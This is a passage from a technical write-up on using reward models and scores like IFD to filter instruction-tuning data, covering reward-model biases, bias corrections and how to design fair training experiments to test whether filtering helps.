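A shift of this size can affect which pairs are discarded. If scores are normally distributed and the half with long prompts averages 0.39 standard deviations below the half with short ones, discarding the lowest-scoring fifth of the data removes about 25% of the pairs with long prompts and 15% of those with short ones. With a difference of 0.02, the two rates are almost the same. The effect depends heavily on the reward model, and a developer can measure it by comparing the removal rates for long and short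 prompts.

When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced all the prompts with one general instruction, the reward models still scored answers originally written for longer and shorter prompts quite differently. Something in the answers themselves must therefore have contributed, not only the length of the prompt. Long prompts aren't always hard, but they often contain documents, detailed specifications or several requirements, and a developer may want the model to learn from such prompts.

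### Methods that keep difficult examples on purpose

Some selection methods look for difficulty instead of avoiding it. A widely used score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*. It compares how well a language model predicts an answer with and without the prompt:

IFD(x, y) = L(y | x) / L(y)

L(y | x) is the average loss per token of answer y given prompt x, and L(y) is the same average without the prompt. If the loss is 2.0 without the prompt and 1.2 with it, IFD is 0.6. If the prompt lowers the loss only to 1.9, IFD is 0.95. A high value means the prompt helps little in predicting the answer, which the researchers interpret as difficulty. If IFD is above 1, the prompt makes the answer harder to predict, so they assume that the two don't belong together and drop the pair. They then train on the highest-scoring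 pairs that remain.

In 100 comparisons by human judges, a model trained on 5% of Alpaca, chosen in this way, won 49 and lost 26 against a model trained on all of it. Training on the pairs with the lowest IFD gave the worst results of any selection method in the study.

A high IFD score may reflect how open-ended a prompt is more than how difficult it is. In the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD, the most common instructions were to write or generate a story, while in the bottom 5% they were to rewrite or edit a sentence. A story prompt allows many more answers than an editing prompt, which almost determines the answer.

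A later version replaces the average loss with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so the ratio becomes exp(L(y | x) − L(y)). The limit of 1 stays the same, but the pairs can rank differently. For example, a pair with a loss of 0.5 with the prompt and 1.0 without it scores 0.50 by the first formula and 0.61 by the second, while a pair with losses of 2.4 and 3.2 scores 0.75 and 0.45.

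*Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this version with GPT-2, a very small language model from 2019. On three datasets, GPT-2's IFD rankings correlated at 0.68 to 0.80 with those of the much larger Llama 2 7B. The rankings matched less closely at the top, where 24% to 42% of the pairs in GPT-2's top 5% were also in Llama's.

Filtering by IFD and filtering by reward score can easily discard samples that the other method would keep. A careful correction of a sentence may earn a high reward, yet the IFD filter discards it because the prompt gives most of the answer away. A wrong answer can instead have a high IFD and a low reward. For example, a model that can work out that 2³ + 3² is 17 assigns a low probability to the answer 11, so that answer has a high loss, which raises its IFD. The reward filter correctly discards that pair. But a correct answer to a difficult prompt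 can also have a high loss, and the reward model may wrongly give it a low score.

IFD can also favour irrelevant answers. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) gives the example of an answer for which the prompt raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. Its IFD would be 0.99, close to the best possible value, even though the answer hardly depends on the prompt. A good reward model should give such an answer a low score. IFD can also depend on small details of wording. In another example from the paper, changing "average" to "mean" in a prompt made the IFD drop sharply.

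Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, compared IFD with DEITA, which uses learned scorers for instruction complexity and pair quality. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10% of a version of Alpaca with GPT-4 answers. Selecting by IFD led to a higher score on AlpacaEval 2 (14.9 against 12.1), while selecting by DEITA led to a higher score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks (40.9 against 35.5). Because DEITA also rewards complex prompts, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of difficulty, but it suggests that the choice of score changes what the model becomes good at.

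Han and Huang also tested whether difficult examples help a model with related tasks when used as demonstrations in its prompt. On two datasets, the top tenth by IFD and the top tenth by helpfulness as a demonstration shared 10.1% and 14.4% of their examples, compared with 10% expected by chance. Across the full rankings, the correlations were positive but moderate, at 0.39 and 0.26, although Han and Huang call the relationship negative in their abstract. Difficulty alone is therefore not a good enough reason to restore a pair that the reward model rejected.

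### Keeping the prompt and rewriting the answer

If the audit finds many hard prompts with defective answers, the developer can rewrite the answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this with coding data. Earlier versions of Llama 3 graded each answer 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for style, and Meta kept only answers that scored 1 on both. Benchmark results then got worse, mainly because the filter had disproportionately removed hard prompts. Meta revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, and reports that this gave a good balance of quality and difficulty.

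This is direct evidence that losing hard prompts can harm the trained model. It comes from an LLM judge with a very strict threshold, though, and the paper gives no figures for the drop or the recovery.

If a model rewrites an answer until a judge or reward model accepts it, the result may contain exactly the errors that the judge or reward model cannot detect. If no available model can do the task, rewriting only replaces one wrong answer with another, and the developer has to pay an expert to write the answer or drop the prompt.

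### Checking maths and code automatically

For maths and code, a program can often test the answer by comparing the final result with a known one or by running the code. Such a check has no prompt offset and is unaffected by style. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes about a million synthetic coding dialogues that Meta built using such checks. Each solution went through a parser, a linter (which looks for common mistakes) and unit tests (which run the code on sample inputs). When a solution failed, the model received the error message and tried again. A filter that deleted every failure would have lost the roughly 20% of solutions that were wrong at first but then corrected.

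Passing the unit tests does not prove that a solution is correct, because the model wrote both the tests and the code and could change either after a failure. Ordinary chat answers also mix code with prose, or contain pseudocode and fragments that can't run by themselves, so Meta used an LLM judge for them. In maths, wrong steps can lead to a right result, and Meta trained reward models to remove solutions with faulty reasoning.

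A checker also can't supply a good answer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the checker gives them all zero, so it can't show which came closest. The paper instead tried a language model that grades individual steps. When used as the reward for training without an answer key, this model did as well as the key on a full set of maths problems but worse on the hard ones. Developers without a key are therefore worst off with hard prompts, which are the ones they most want to rescue.

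Language models can still help to check hard answers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared plain LLM judges with judges that could use external tools, on pairs of right and wrong solutions to 483 maths problems. The judges with tools did better, by a wider margin than on easier maths benchmarks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to very difficult maths problems, step by step. All three judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct ones. A model may therefore be able to check a hard answer even if it can't reliably produce one.

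### Asking a second scorer

For most other tasks no program can check the answer, but a second scorer may recognise good pairs that the first one missed. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, an example passed the first scorer if its reward score was in the top quarter. The second scorer was Llama 3 itself, which graded general English on three points (accuracy, instruction following and presentation) and code on two, and an example passed only with full marks. The paper reports that the two methods often disagreed, without giving a rate, and that using both gave the best recall on an internal test set. Meta therefore kept an example if it passed either method.

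Recall is the share of good examples that a method finds. It doesn't measure how many bad examples get through, and keeping every example that either method approves can only increase that number. If each method approved a quarter of the data and their choices were independent, together they would keep 44%.

A filter that removes only the lowest scores can use two scorers and discard a pair only if both score it below their cutoffs. Suppose each scorer alone would discard 60% of the defective pairs and 20% of the sound but difficult ones. If their errors are independent, the joint rule discards 36% of the defective pairs and 4% of the sound ones. If they always make the same errors, the figures stay at 60% and 20%, and the second scorer adds nothing. A second reward model trained on similar comparisons is therefore less useful than a different kind of scorer.

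Meta scored difficulty separately from quality, by prompting Llama 3 to rate it and by counting the intentions in each prompt. When removing near-duplicates, Meta sorted similar conversations by quality multiplied by difficulty, so a hard example could be kept over an easier one with a somewhat better answer.

A second scorer is less reliable on answers that people disagree about. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared human ratings of answers to open-ended questions with scores from language models, reward models and LLM judges. The correlations were substantially lower for answers on which annotators disagreed, and they were also weaker for answers of similar quality. Two scorers may both reject a poem or a piece of advice near the cutoff that many readers would like, and the joint rule would then delete it.

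## Biases that pass from the reward model to the dataset

A reward model may give answers lower scores for features unrelated to quality, such as plain formatting or a particular dialect. A filter based on those scores then removes these answers at a higher rate than others, so the model is trained on fewer of them. Researchers have measured several such biases in reward models, but mostly on benchmarks. Much less is known about how strongly the biases affect filtered datasets and the models trained on them.

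### How a bias changes the data

Suppose half of the answers in a dataset are plain prose, half use bullet points, and both halves are equally good. The reward model's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in each half, but the mean for prose is half a standard deviation lower. Dropping the lowest-scoring 20% of the whole dataset then removes 13% of the bulleted answers and 27% of the prose answers, so the share of prose falls from 50% to 46%.

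A small group loses an even larger share of its examples, because the larger group's scores mostly determine the cutoff. If prose made up only 10% of the data, the same cut would remove 34% of the prose.

Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model the new proportions, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If nothing in the prompt indicates which format to use, the model learns to use bullet points 54% of the time instead of 50%. This shift has little effect if the developer samples answers according to these probabilities. But if the model always takes the most probable option, even a slight majority in the data can lead it to use the same format nearly every time.

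Random errors in the scores also make the filter delete good answers, but they affect both formats alike. With 100 answers in each format, the share deleted from each format would typically differ from 20% by about 3 points, and with 10,000 answers by about 0.3 points. The 14-point gap caused by the bias stays the same as the dataset grows.

Repeating the filter makes a bias worse. Suppose the trained model writes the next dataset in the proportions it has learned, and the developer filters it with the same reward model. The share of prose falls to 46% in the first round, 41% in the second and 37% in the third. Random errors would leave the share close to 50%.

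### Length and formatting

The best-documented bias favours long and heavily formatted answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to separate this bias from the ability to recognise a correct answer. GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each chat, maths and code prompt, then rewrote them to give three versions of each: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The short chat answers average 40 tokens, while the correct answers with formatting average 423.

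Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The incorrect answer is more elaborate in the three hard comparisons, the correct answer is more elaborate in the three easy ones, and the two answers have the same style in the three in the normal split.

In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence that said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised the score to 4.66.

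The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models tested in 2024. Guessing would give 50.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest average, yet it did worse than random guessing when the wrong answer had the more appealing style. SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO, did better on the hard split than on the easy one, so it seems to favour short answers.

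*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on the hard split and found accuracies between 44% and 69%, using a slightly different average. The best model, a 3-billion-parameter model from the newer Skywork-V2 series, reached only 55% on chat, and the other seven scored between 17% and 33%. *HARVE* did not test the largest Skywork-V2 models, which *Patterning in Practice* describes as the most robust to length and formatting.

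Part of the bias toward longer answers comes from the preference data. According to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice*, annotators in open preference datasets chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time. Reward models amplify this mild imbalance. Some of the preference is justified, because a detailed answer is often more useful. A filter that raises a dataset's average length is therefore not necessarily biased.

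Some evidence suggests that the bias reaches the trained model. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four language models trained by reinforcement learning with different reward models. When the reward model was more accurate on the hard chat comparisons, the trained model's benchmark result depended less on length and formatting. However, the comparison covers only four models, and reinforcement learning pushes much harder towards high scores than a filter that keeps 80% of the data.

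### Social stereotypes

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model is free of social bias. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models, on StereoSet, a dataset of short texts with alternative continuations, one of which fits a stereotype while another contradicts it. They counted how often each model scored the stereotypical continuation higher in 2,123 such pairs.

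Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B favoured the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, an average close to neutral because opposite tendencies cancelled out. It favoured the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about professions, but in 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 clearly favoured gender stereotypes and none clearly favoured the alternative.

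Among the 24 models with published RewardBench results, higher-scoring models tended to avoid stereotypes more often for race (correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation for gender was −0.37, which could be due to chance. RewardBench scores were also unrelated to the size of gender bias on WinoGender, a set of sentences that differ only in their pronouns.

Tests of the same bias can give different results. ArmoRM favoured neither male nor female pronouns on WinoGender, but on StereoSet it favoured the gender stereotype in 67% of pairs, more than any of the other four models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely.

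A model can also avoid stereotypes by favoring irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text reduced this to 13%, so the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

These percentages measure how often one sentence outscores another, not the size of the gap, so they can't be used to predict how many examples a filter would remove. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test the reward models on data selection.

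### Dialect and language

The evidence on dialect is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) used automatic rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench examples into African American English. The accuracy of 17 reward models fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the original answers higher than the translated ones.

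On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, though, six models scored mainstream American English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts were mostly tweets and had no prompts, so they are unlike instruction data. But the translation rules can introduce errors, and these errors, rather than the dialect, may explain some of the lower scores for translated text.

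Mire and colleagues report gaps of 0.44 to 1.03 for the translated answers. Each figure is the average difference between paired scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences, so even a small difference gives a large value if it is nearly the same in every pair. These figures can't be compared with the half standard deviation in the invented example, which is measured against the spread of all scores.

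In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in mainstream English and African American English, with the same correct answer each time. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. Scores tended to be higher for mainstream English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter will remove more examples in one dialect than in the other.

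The differences between languages are larger and, unexpectedly, tend to favor languages with less text on the web. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) scored the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Four reward models gave the lowest average scores to English and some of the highest to Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew. The rank correlation between the amount of web text in a language and its scores was −0.81.

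Zhou and colleagues also applied a single cutoff to all languages, so their study is the closest of these to a pooled cut. In the main comparison, with the cutoff at the median score, the share of answers that a reward model accepted on a single type of task differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. In a separate safety example, a Skywork model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. If the scores in both languages were normally distributed with the same spread, their means would be about 1.2 standard deviations apart, more than twice the gap in the invented example.

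The usual benchmarks would not reveal the shift in scores between languages, because it acts like an offset shared by all the prompts in one language and so applies to both answers in a pair. The Skywork model still picked the better answer in 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian ones.

In a multilingual dataset, a single score cutoff for all languages could thus remove too much English and keep too many bad answers in other languages. *M-RewardBench* (2024) also found that reward models perform significantly worse outside English, which makes their scores less reliable there. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, subtracting a separate offset from each language's scores reduced the differences in acceptance between languages by 61% on average. It could not remove them completely, partly because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others.

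### Answers on which people disagree

Many open-ended requests have no single best answer, but a reward model may still score equally good answers differently. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended prompts. Reward-model scores matched human judgments less closely when answers were similar in quality or annotators disagreed.

Some of this drop is expected even if the reward model makes errors of the same size everywhere, because restricting the data to answers with similar ratings lowers the correlation. A rough score is enough to correctly order two answers with average ratings of 1 and 5, but it may not be enough for answers rated 3.4 and 3.6.

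A low correlation also doesn't show whether the errors are random or consistently count against one kind of poem. Consistent errors would narrow the dataset by removing that kind, whereas random errors would remove equally good poems more or less evenly.

If a filter removes the few unusual answers in a dataset, a developer may have trouble replacing them with synthetic data, because language models already give similar answers. When *Artificial Hivemind* asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The study did not establish the cause, so it is not evidence that reward models produced the similarity.

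### Attempts to correct the biases

One way to reduce a bias is to change the reward model's training data. *Patterning in Practice* estimates how giving more weight to each preference pair would change the model's loss on the three splits of RM-Bench. It then calculates weights that should make the model better on the hard split but worse on the easy one, and retrains the model with them.

For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard split and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy split, so the average hardly changed. The fall on the easy split is expected because style points to the correct answer there, and a model that ignores style loses that clue. But the method uses RM-Bench to choose the weights, so a gain on RM-Bench is weaker evidence than a gain on a separate test. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

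The reweighting also made the model worse at a group of safety comparisons in which the correct answer helps with a request that sounds alarming but is harmless. The researchers traced this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation. A version with more detailed targets gained 10.2 points on the hard split and 1.7 points overall, but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

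*HARVE* instead edits the reward model without any training. The last layer of a reward model multiplies each number in its internal state by a weight and adds the results. Suppose there were only two numbers, one for correctness with a weight of 2 and one for polish with a weight of 1. A good plain answer with values 3 and 0 would score 6, and a worse but polished one with values 2 and 3 would score 7. Setting the weight for polish to zero would change the scores to 6 and 4.

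A real model has no single number that represents polish. Liu, Bo and colleagues therefore took pairs in which the reward model had preferred a flawed answer, and averaged the differences between the model's internal states for the flawed and good answers. This gave a direction for each type of flaw, such as fake authority or missing caveats. They then subtracted the part of the weights along these directions.

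The edit improved accuracy on the hard split of RM-Bench by 1 to 21 points for seven of the eight models and left the eighth almost unchanged. Accuracy still fell in some domains, with one model dropping from 36% to 29% on maths and another from 44% to 37% on code, probably because the directions also carried useful information.

For every model, the researchers chose a strength above 1, which subtracts more than the whole component. In the two-number example, a strength of 1.5 would change the weight for polish from 1 to −0.5, so the reward model would penalise polish. A filter using such a model could then be biased against polished responses.

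Suppressing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither happened without the penalty. One likely reason is that a length penalty discourages cautious qualifications, which make answers longer.

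A bias correction can appear to work across all prompts but fail among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method meant to remove the correlation between length and reward. Across all prompts, the average size of that correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now scored longer answers lower, and for three of them this relationship was stronger than the original one. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared without another taking its place.

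None of these studies filtered instruction data and trained a model on what was left. The tests of *Patterning in Practice* and *HARVE* described here used benchmarks, the length penalty was used in reinforcement learning, and the retest of the published method used best-of-n. The work on offsets for each language comes closest to filtering, because the researchers measured how many answers passed a common cutoff.

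A filter probably causes less substitution than reinforcement learning, since it can only choose among existing answers and usually keeps most of them. But if a developer subtracts a length penalty from the scores before making the cut, for example, the filter may still remove careful answers with caveats and keep short, overconfident ones.

### Comparing the data before and after the cut

A developer can detect many of these effects by measuring the same features in the full dataset and in the filtered one. Length, formatting, language and refusal rate are cheap to measure and cover most of the known problems. In an invented dataset of 100,000 pairs, from which a filter removed 20%, the comparison might look like this:

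| Feature | Before | After | Share of the group removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer length | 180 words | 205 words | – |
| Answers with lists or headings | 40% | 44% | 12% |
| Answers in languages other than English | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Refusals | 2.0% | 0.8% | 68% |

The last column follows from the other two. If a group's share of the data changes from s to s′ and the filter keeps a fraction q of all pairs, the group's removal rate is

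1 − q × s′ / s

For refusals, the fraction removed is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 / 2.0, or 68%. Their share of the dataset changed by only 1.2 points, so a developer who looked only at shares could miss that the filter had removed two thirds of them. RIP removed nearly all prompts that led to refusals, so the fraction removed is worth checking even when refusals are rare.

Chance can't explain changes of this size. Removing 20,000 of 100,000 pairs at random would typically change a share of 40% by less than 0.1 points. Measurement errors are a greater risk. Language-detection software can fail on mixed text, and the tool Zhou and colleagues used labelled 44% of their prompts with Hindi content in an English frame as English. A search for typical refusal phrases will also miss some refusals, so someone should check a sample by hand.

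If readers have labelled enough pairs from the whole dataset, the developer can tell bias from a real difference in quality by comparing removal rates among only the answers labelled sound. If the filter removed 25% of the sound answers in plain prose but 10% of those with lists, the difference isn't explained by quality as the readers judged it.

A more direct test changes one feature and leaves the content alone:

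1. Take about 200 good answers from the dataset.
2. Make a second version of each, for example by removing the headings and lists or by translating both prompt and answer.
3. Check that the new versions are still correct and complete.
4. Score both versions and divide the average difference by the standard deviation of all scores in the dataset.

The result is in the same units as the invented example. A value of 0.05 has little effect in a single cut, but with a value of 0.5, a 20% cut could remove one group at twice the rate of another. If the bias is large, the developer can choose a different reward model or set a separate cutoff for each group, then repeat the comparison on all the features, including those that showed little bias the first time.

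## Testing whether the filter improved instruction following

A filter can remove mostly bad pairs and preserve the mix of tasks without improving the trained model. To test whether it helps, a developer has to train models on different versions of the data and compare them. Few published studies have done this for reward-model filtering before supervised fine-tuning, and some leave out the comparison needed to distinguish the effect of good selection from the effect of using less data.

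### The training sets to compare

A fair test uses the same base model and training settings throughout and changes only the data. If the filter keeps 80,000 of 100,000 pairs, the developer needs at least three training sets:

- the full 100,000 pairs
- the 80,000 filtered pairs
- a same-size random control, which is 80,000 pairs drawn at random from the full data

Comparing the filtered data with the full data tells the developer whether to use the filter, but the result combines two effects:

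filtered − full = (filtered − random) + (random − full)

Each word stands for the benchmark score of the model trained on that data. The first difference on the right measures whether the reward scores chose better pairs than chance would. The second measures the effect of having less data, regardless of which pairs are missing. This effect is often negative, but when it is positive, even a useless filter appears to improve the model.

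Reward models tend to favour long answers, so a useful control is a random sample with the same mix of answer lengths as the filtered data. The developer can build it by sorting the full data into length bands and randomly drawing as many pairs from each band as the filter kept. If a model trained on the filtered data does no better than one trained on this sample, selecting by length alone would have worked as well.

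### Training on the discarded pairs

A filter that removes few pairs is hard to test because the filtered data and the random control are similar. If the filter keeps 80% of the pairs, about 20% of the random control consists of pairs it would have discarded, while the filtered data contains none. The test therefore measures the harm done by a 20% share of low-scoring pairs, and that harm may be small even if the pairs are bad.

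Training one model on only the 20,000 discarded pairs and another on 20,000 random pairs gives a much larger contrast, because low-scoring pairs make up 100% of the first set and 20% of the second. If the harm grows in proportion to that share, the difference between the models is four times as large as in the main test. For a retention rate q, the factor is q / (1 − q), so the extra comparison is most useful when the filter removes a small share of the pairs.

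If the model trained on discarded pairs does as well as the one trained on random pairs, the filter is probably not worth using. If it does worse, the discarded pairs may contain errors, or they may cover a narrow range of tasks and still be useful alongside the rest of the data.

### How many training runs

Changing only the random seed used in training can change a model's score by more than a filter is likely to. The seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Its accuracy on a set of reasoning questions was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

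They also give a standard formula for the number of runs needed per training set:

n ≥ 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × s / Δ )²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference the developer wants to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

Ordinary chat data may produce less noise. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on five random samples from each of two large datasets. The standard deviation of the average benchmark result was between 0.5 and 0.9 points. The table applies the formula to a typical value from that range and to the 4.4 points in the Greek experiment.

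| Difference to detect | Runs per training set, s = 0.8 | Runs per training set, s = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 54 | 1,626 |
| 1 point | 14 | 407 |
| 2 points | 4 | 102 |

These numbers are slightly too low when they are small, because the developer also has to estimate s from the runs. Three runs are too few to estimate s well. In the Greek experiment, the 95% interval for s went from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

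The number of runs needed falls with the square of the difference, so a contrast four times as large needs a sixteenth as many. A first test with the discarded pairs therefore takes little compute, especially since the training sets are also smaller. Each random-control run should use a new random sample, because one unusually good or bad sample could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the filter.

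### Training steps, judges and answer length

Developers usually train for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the data, so the full dataset gets more training steps than the smaller sets. With three epochs and 100 pairs per step, the model takes 3,000 steps on 100,000 pairs and 2,400 on 80,000. Training on the smaller sets for 3.75 epochs makes the steps equal but repeats each pair more often. The filtered data and its random control already have equal steps, though the filtered answers may contain more tokens if the filter tends to keep longer ones.

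The reward model that filtered the data should not grade the results, since the trained model may have learned to write answers that score well on that reward model rather than answers people prefer. It is better to use a different LLM as the judge, and better still to use two, because the gains from RIP on chat benchmarks almost vanished when the judge changed. The judge should see each pair of answers in both orders. When Du and colleagues evaluated *MoDS*, they counted a win only if a model won in both orders, or won in one and tied in the other.

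Judges also tend to prefer long answers, so the developer should use a length-controlled score, such as the one in AlpacaEval 2, and report the average answer length. It also helps to run a benchmark that needs no judge, such as IFEval, which uses a program to check whether an answer obeys instructions like a word limit. Tests of maths, code and knowledge can show whether the filter has removed data the model needed.

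The developer should choose the retention rate using separate validation prompts. If the developer instead tries six rates on the test prompts and reports the best score, that score will be too high on average, even if the filter does nothing.

### A direct test on tool calling

The most direct published test of reward filtering for supervised fine-tuning concerns tool calling, in which a model answers a request by calling an external function with the right name and parameters. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, trained a reward model on 180,000 pairs of correct and incorrect calls. They added a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

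−log σ( r_correct − r_incorrect ) + η ( r_correct + r_incorrect )²

The constant η was 0.01. If two calls score 5 and 3, subtracting 4 from both leaves the first term unchanged but reduces the sum in the second from 8 to 0. The penalty therefore pulls the midpoint between a correct and an incorrect call towards zero for every prompt. This limits the prompt offset, which should make it more reasonable to use one cutoff for all prompts.

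Agarwal and colleagues then scored 16,000 examples from four other sources, kept the highest-scoring half and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on that half. They compared this model with models trained on all the examples or on a random half, using six sets of test results.

| Training data | API-Bank, level 1 | API-Bank, level 2 | Average of the other four | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
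| None (original model) | 67.9 | 66.2 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| All 16,000 examples | 57.4 | 63.5 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| Random 8,000 | 49.9 | 54.1 | 61.7 | 58.4 |
| Highest-scoring 8,000 | 63.7 | 66.2 | 61.3 | 62.5 |

Training on the filtered data gave an overall score 1.5 points higher than training on the full data. By the formula for the two effects, choosing better examples added 4.1 points and having fewer examples subtracted 2.6. Without the random control, the 1.5-point gain would have made the filter look much less effective than it was.

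The whole gain from filtering comes from API-Bank. On the other four tests, the three fine-tuned models did about equally well, with the model trained on a random half of the data slightly ahead. On API-Bank, fine-tuning on the full data or a random half made the original model worse, and filtering prevented most of that decline. Some of the examples may have conflicted with API-Bank's requirements, and the filter may have removed many of them.

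The benchmarks mostly compare the model's tool calls with known correct ones, so a judge's bias toward long answers can't explain the result. However, Agarwal and colleagues report only one score per training set, without repeated seeds. They also trained each model for one epoch, so the model trained on the full dataset took twice as many steps as the filtered one. The result may not extend to general reward models, most of which were worse than ToolRM at telling correct calls from incorrect ones.

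### Same-size comparisons for a judge model

*Atla Selene Mini* describes a similar test for a model trained to evaluate other models' answers. The developers compared random subsets of individual datasets with subsets of the same size chosen by ArmoRM, for example 20,000 examples each. They measured how often the resulting model agreed with known preferences and how closely its grades correlated with known grades.

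Because the sizes were equal, the comparison separates the effect of selection from the effect of the amount of data. The benefit varied between datasets, so the developers set a separate threshold for each of the four they filtered and used such training runs to decide whether to include the filtered version. This is sensible for data from many sources, but with several thresholds and datasets to choose from, some of the apparent gains may be luck. The tests also measured judging ability, so they are only indirect evidence about instruction following.

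*MoDS* lacks this kind of comparison. Du and colleagues trained on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, but drew them from the pairs that had already passed the reward filter. Training on this random sample gave clearly worse results than training on 1,000 pairs chosen for diversity. This supports the diversity step but doesn't show what effect the reward filter had.

### Training on the best and worst of five answers

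Bad answers may hurt a model more than very good ones help it. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used Gemma 2 9B, a small chat model, to write five answers to each prompt, and scored them with ArmoRM. The researchers fine-tuned two models on the highest-scoring answers, on the lowest-scoring ones and on answers sampled without regard to score. They also fine-tuned on greedy answers, which Gemma wrote by always picking the most probable next token.

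The table gives the average of the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score and the Arena-Hard score.

| Answers used for training | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 13.92 | 17.42 |
| Random sample | 13.76 | 16.77 |
| Greedy | 13.57 | 16.59 |
| Worst of five | 12.01 | 15.14 |

Training on the best answers instead of random ones added 0.2 and 0.7 points, which could easily be noise. Training on the worst answers lowered results by 1.7 and 1.6 points. If reward scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of five answers are on average equally far from the mean, so distance from the mean doesn't explain why the worst answers had a larger effect. Either the worst answers have faults that matter more in training, or ArmoRM identifies bad answers more reliably than excellent ones. Both explanations favour removing a small fraction at the bottom over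 keeping only the top.

The figures also suggest that such a filter may gain little. One in five of the randomly sampled answers would have been the worst for its prompt. Raising that share from 20% to 100% lowered the score by about 1.7 points, so lowering it to zero should raise the score by about 0.4 points if the harm is proportional. Detecting a gain of that size would take dozens of runs, even with little noise between seeds.

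Every training set in this experiment had the same prompts, and ArmoRM only ranked answers within each prompt, so the prompt offset had no effect. A pooled cut, which compares scores across prompts, could do worse. On the other hand, a competent model wrote all five answers. A filter could help more on an old dataset with many wrong or broken answers.

### Predicting the result from the average reward

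Training many models is expensive, so it would be useful if a dataset's average reward predicted how well a model trained on it would perform. Xu and colleagues tested this by having 19 chat models answer the same prompts and fine-tuning five base models on each set of answers. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure of a dataset and the performance of the resulting models.

| Measure of the dataset | Rank correlation, average over five base models |
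|---|---|
| Mean reward, ArmoRM | 0.57 |
| Mean reward, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 |
| Mean reward, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.87 |
| Mean answer length | 0.59 |
| IFD, using the base model | 0.84 |
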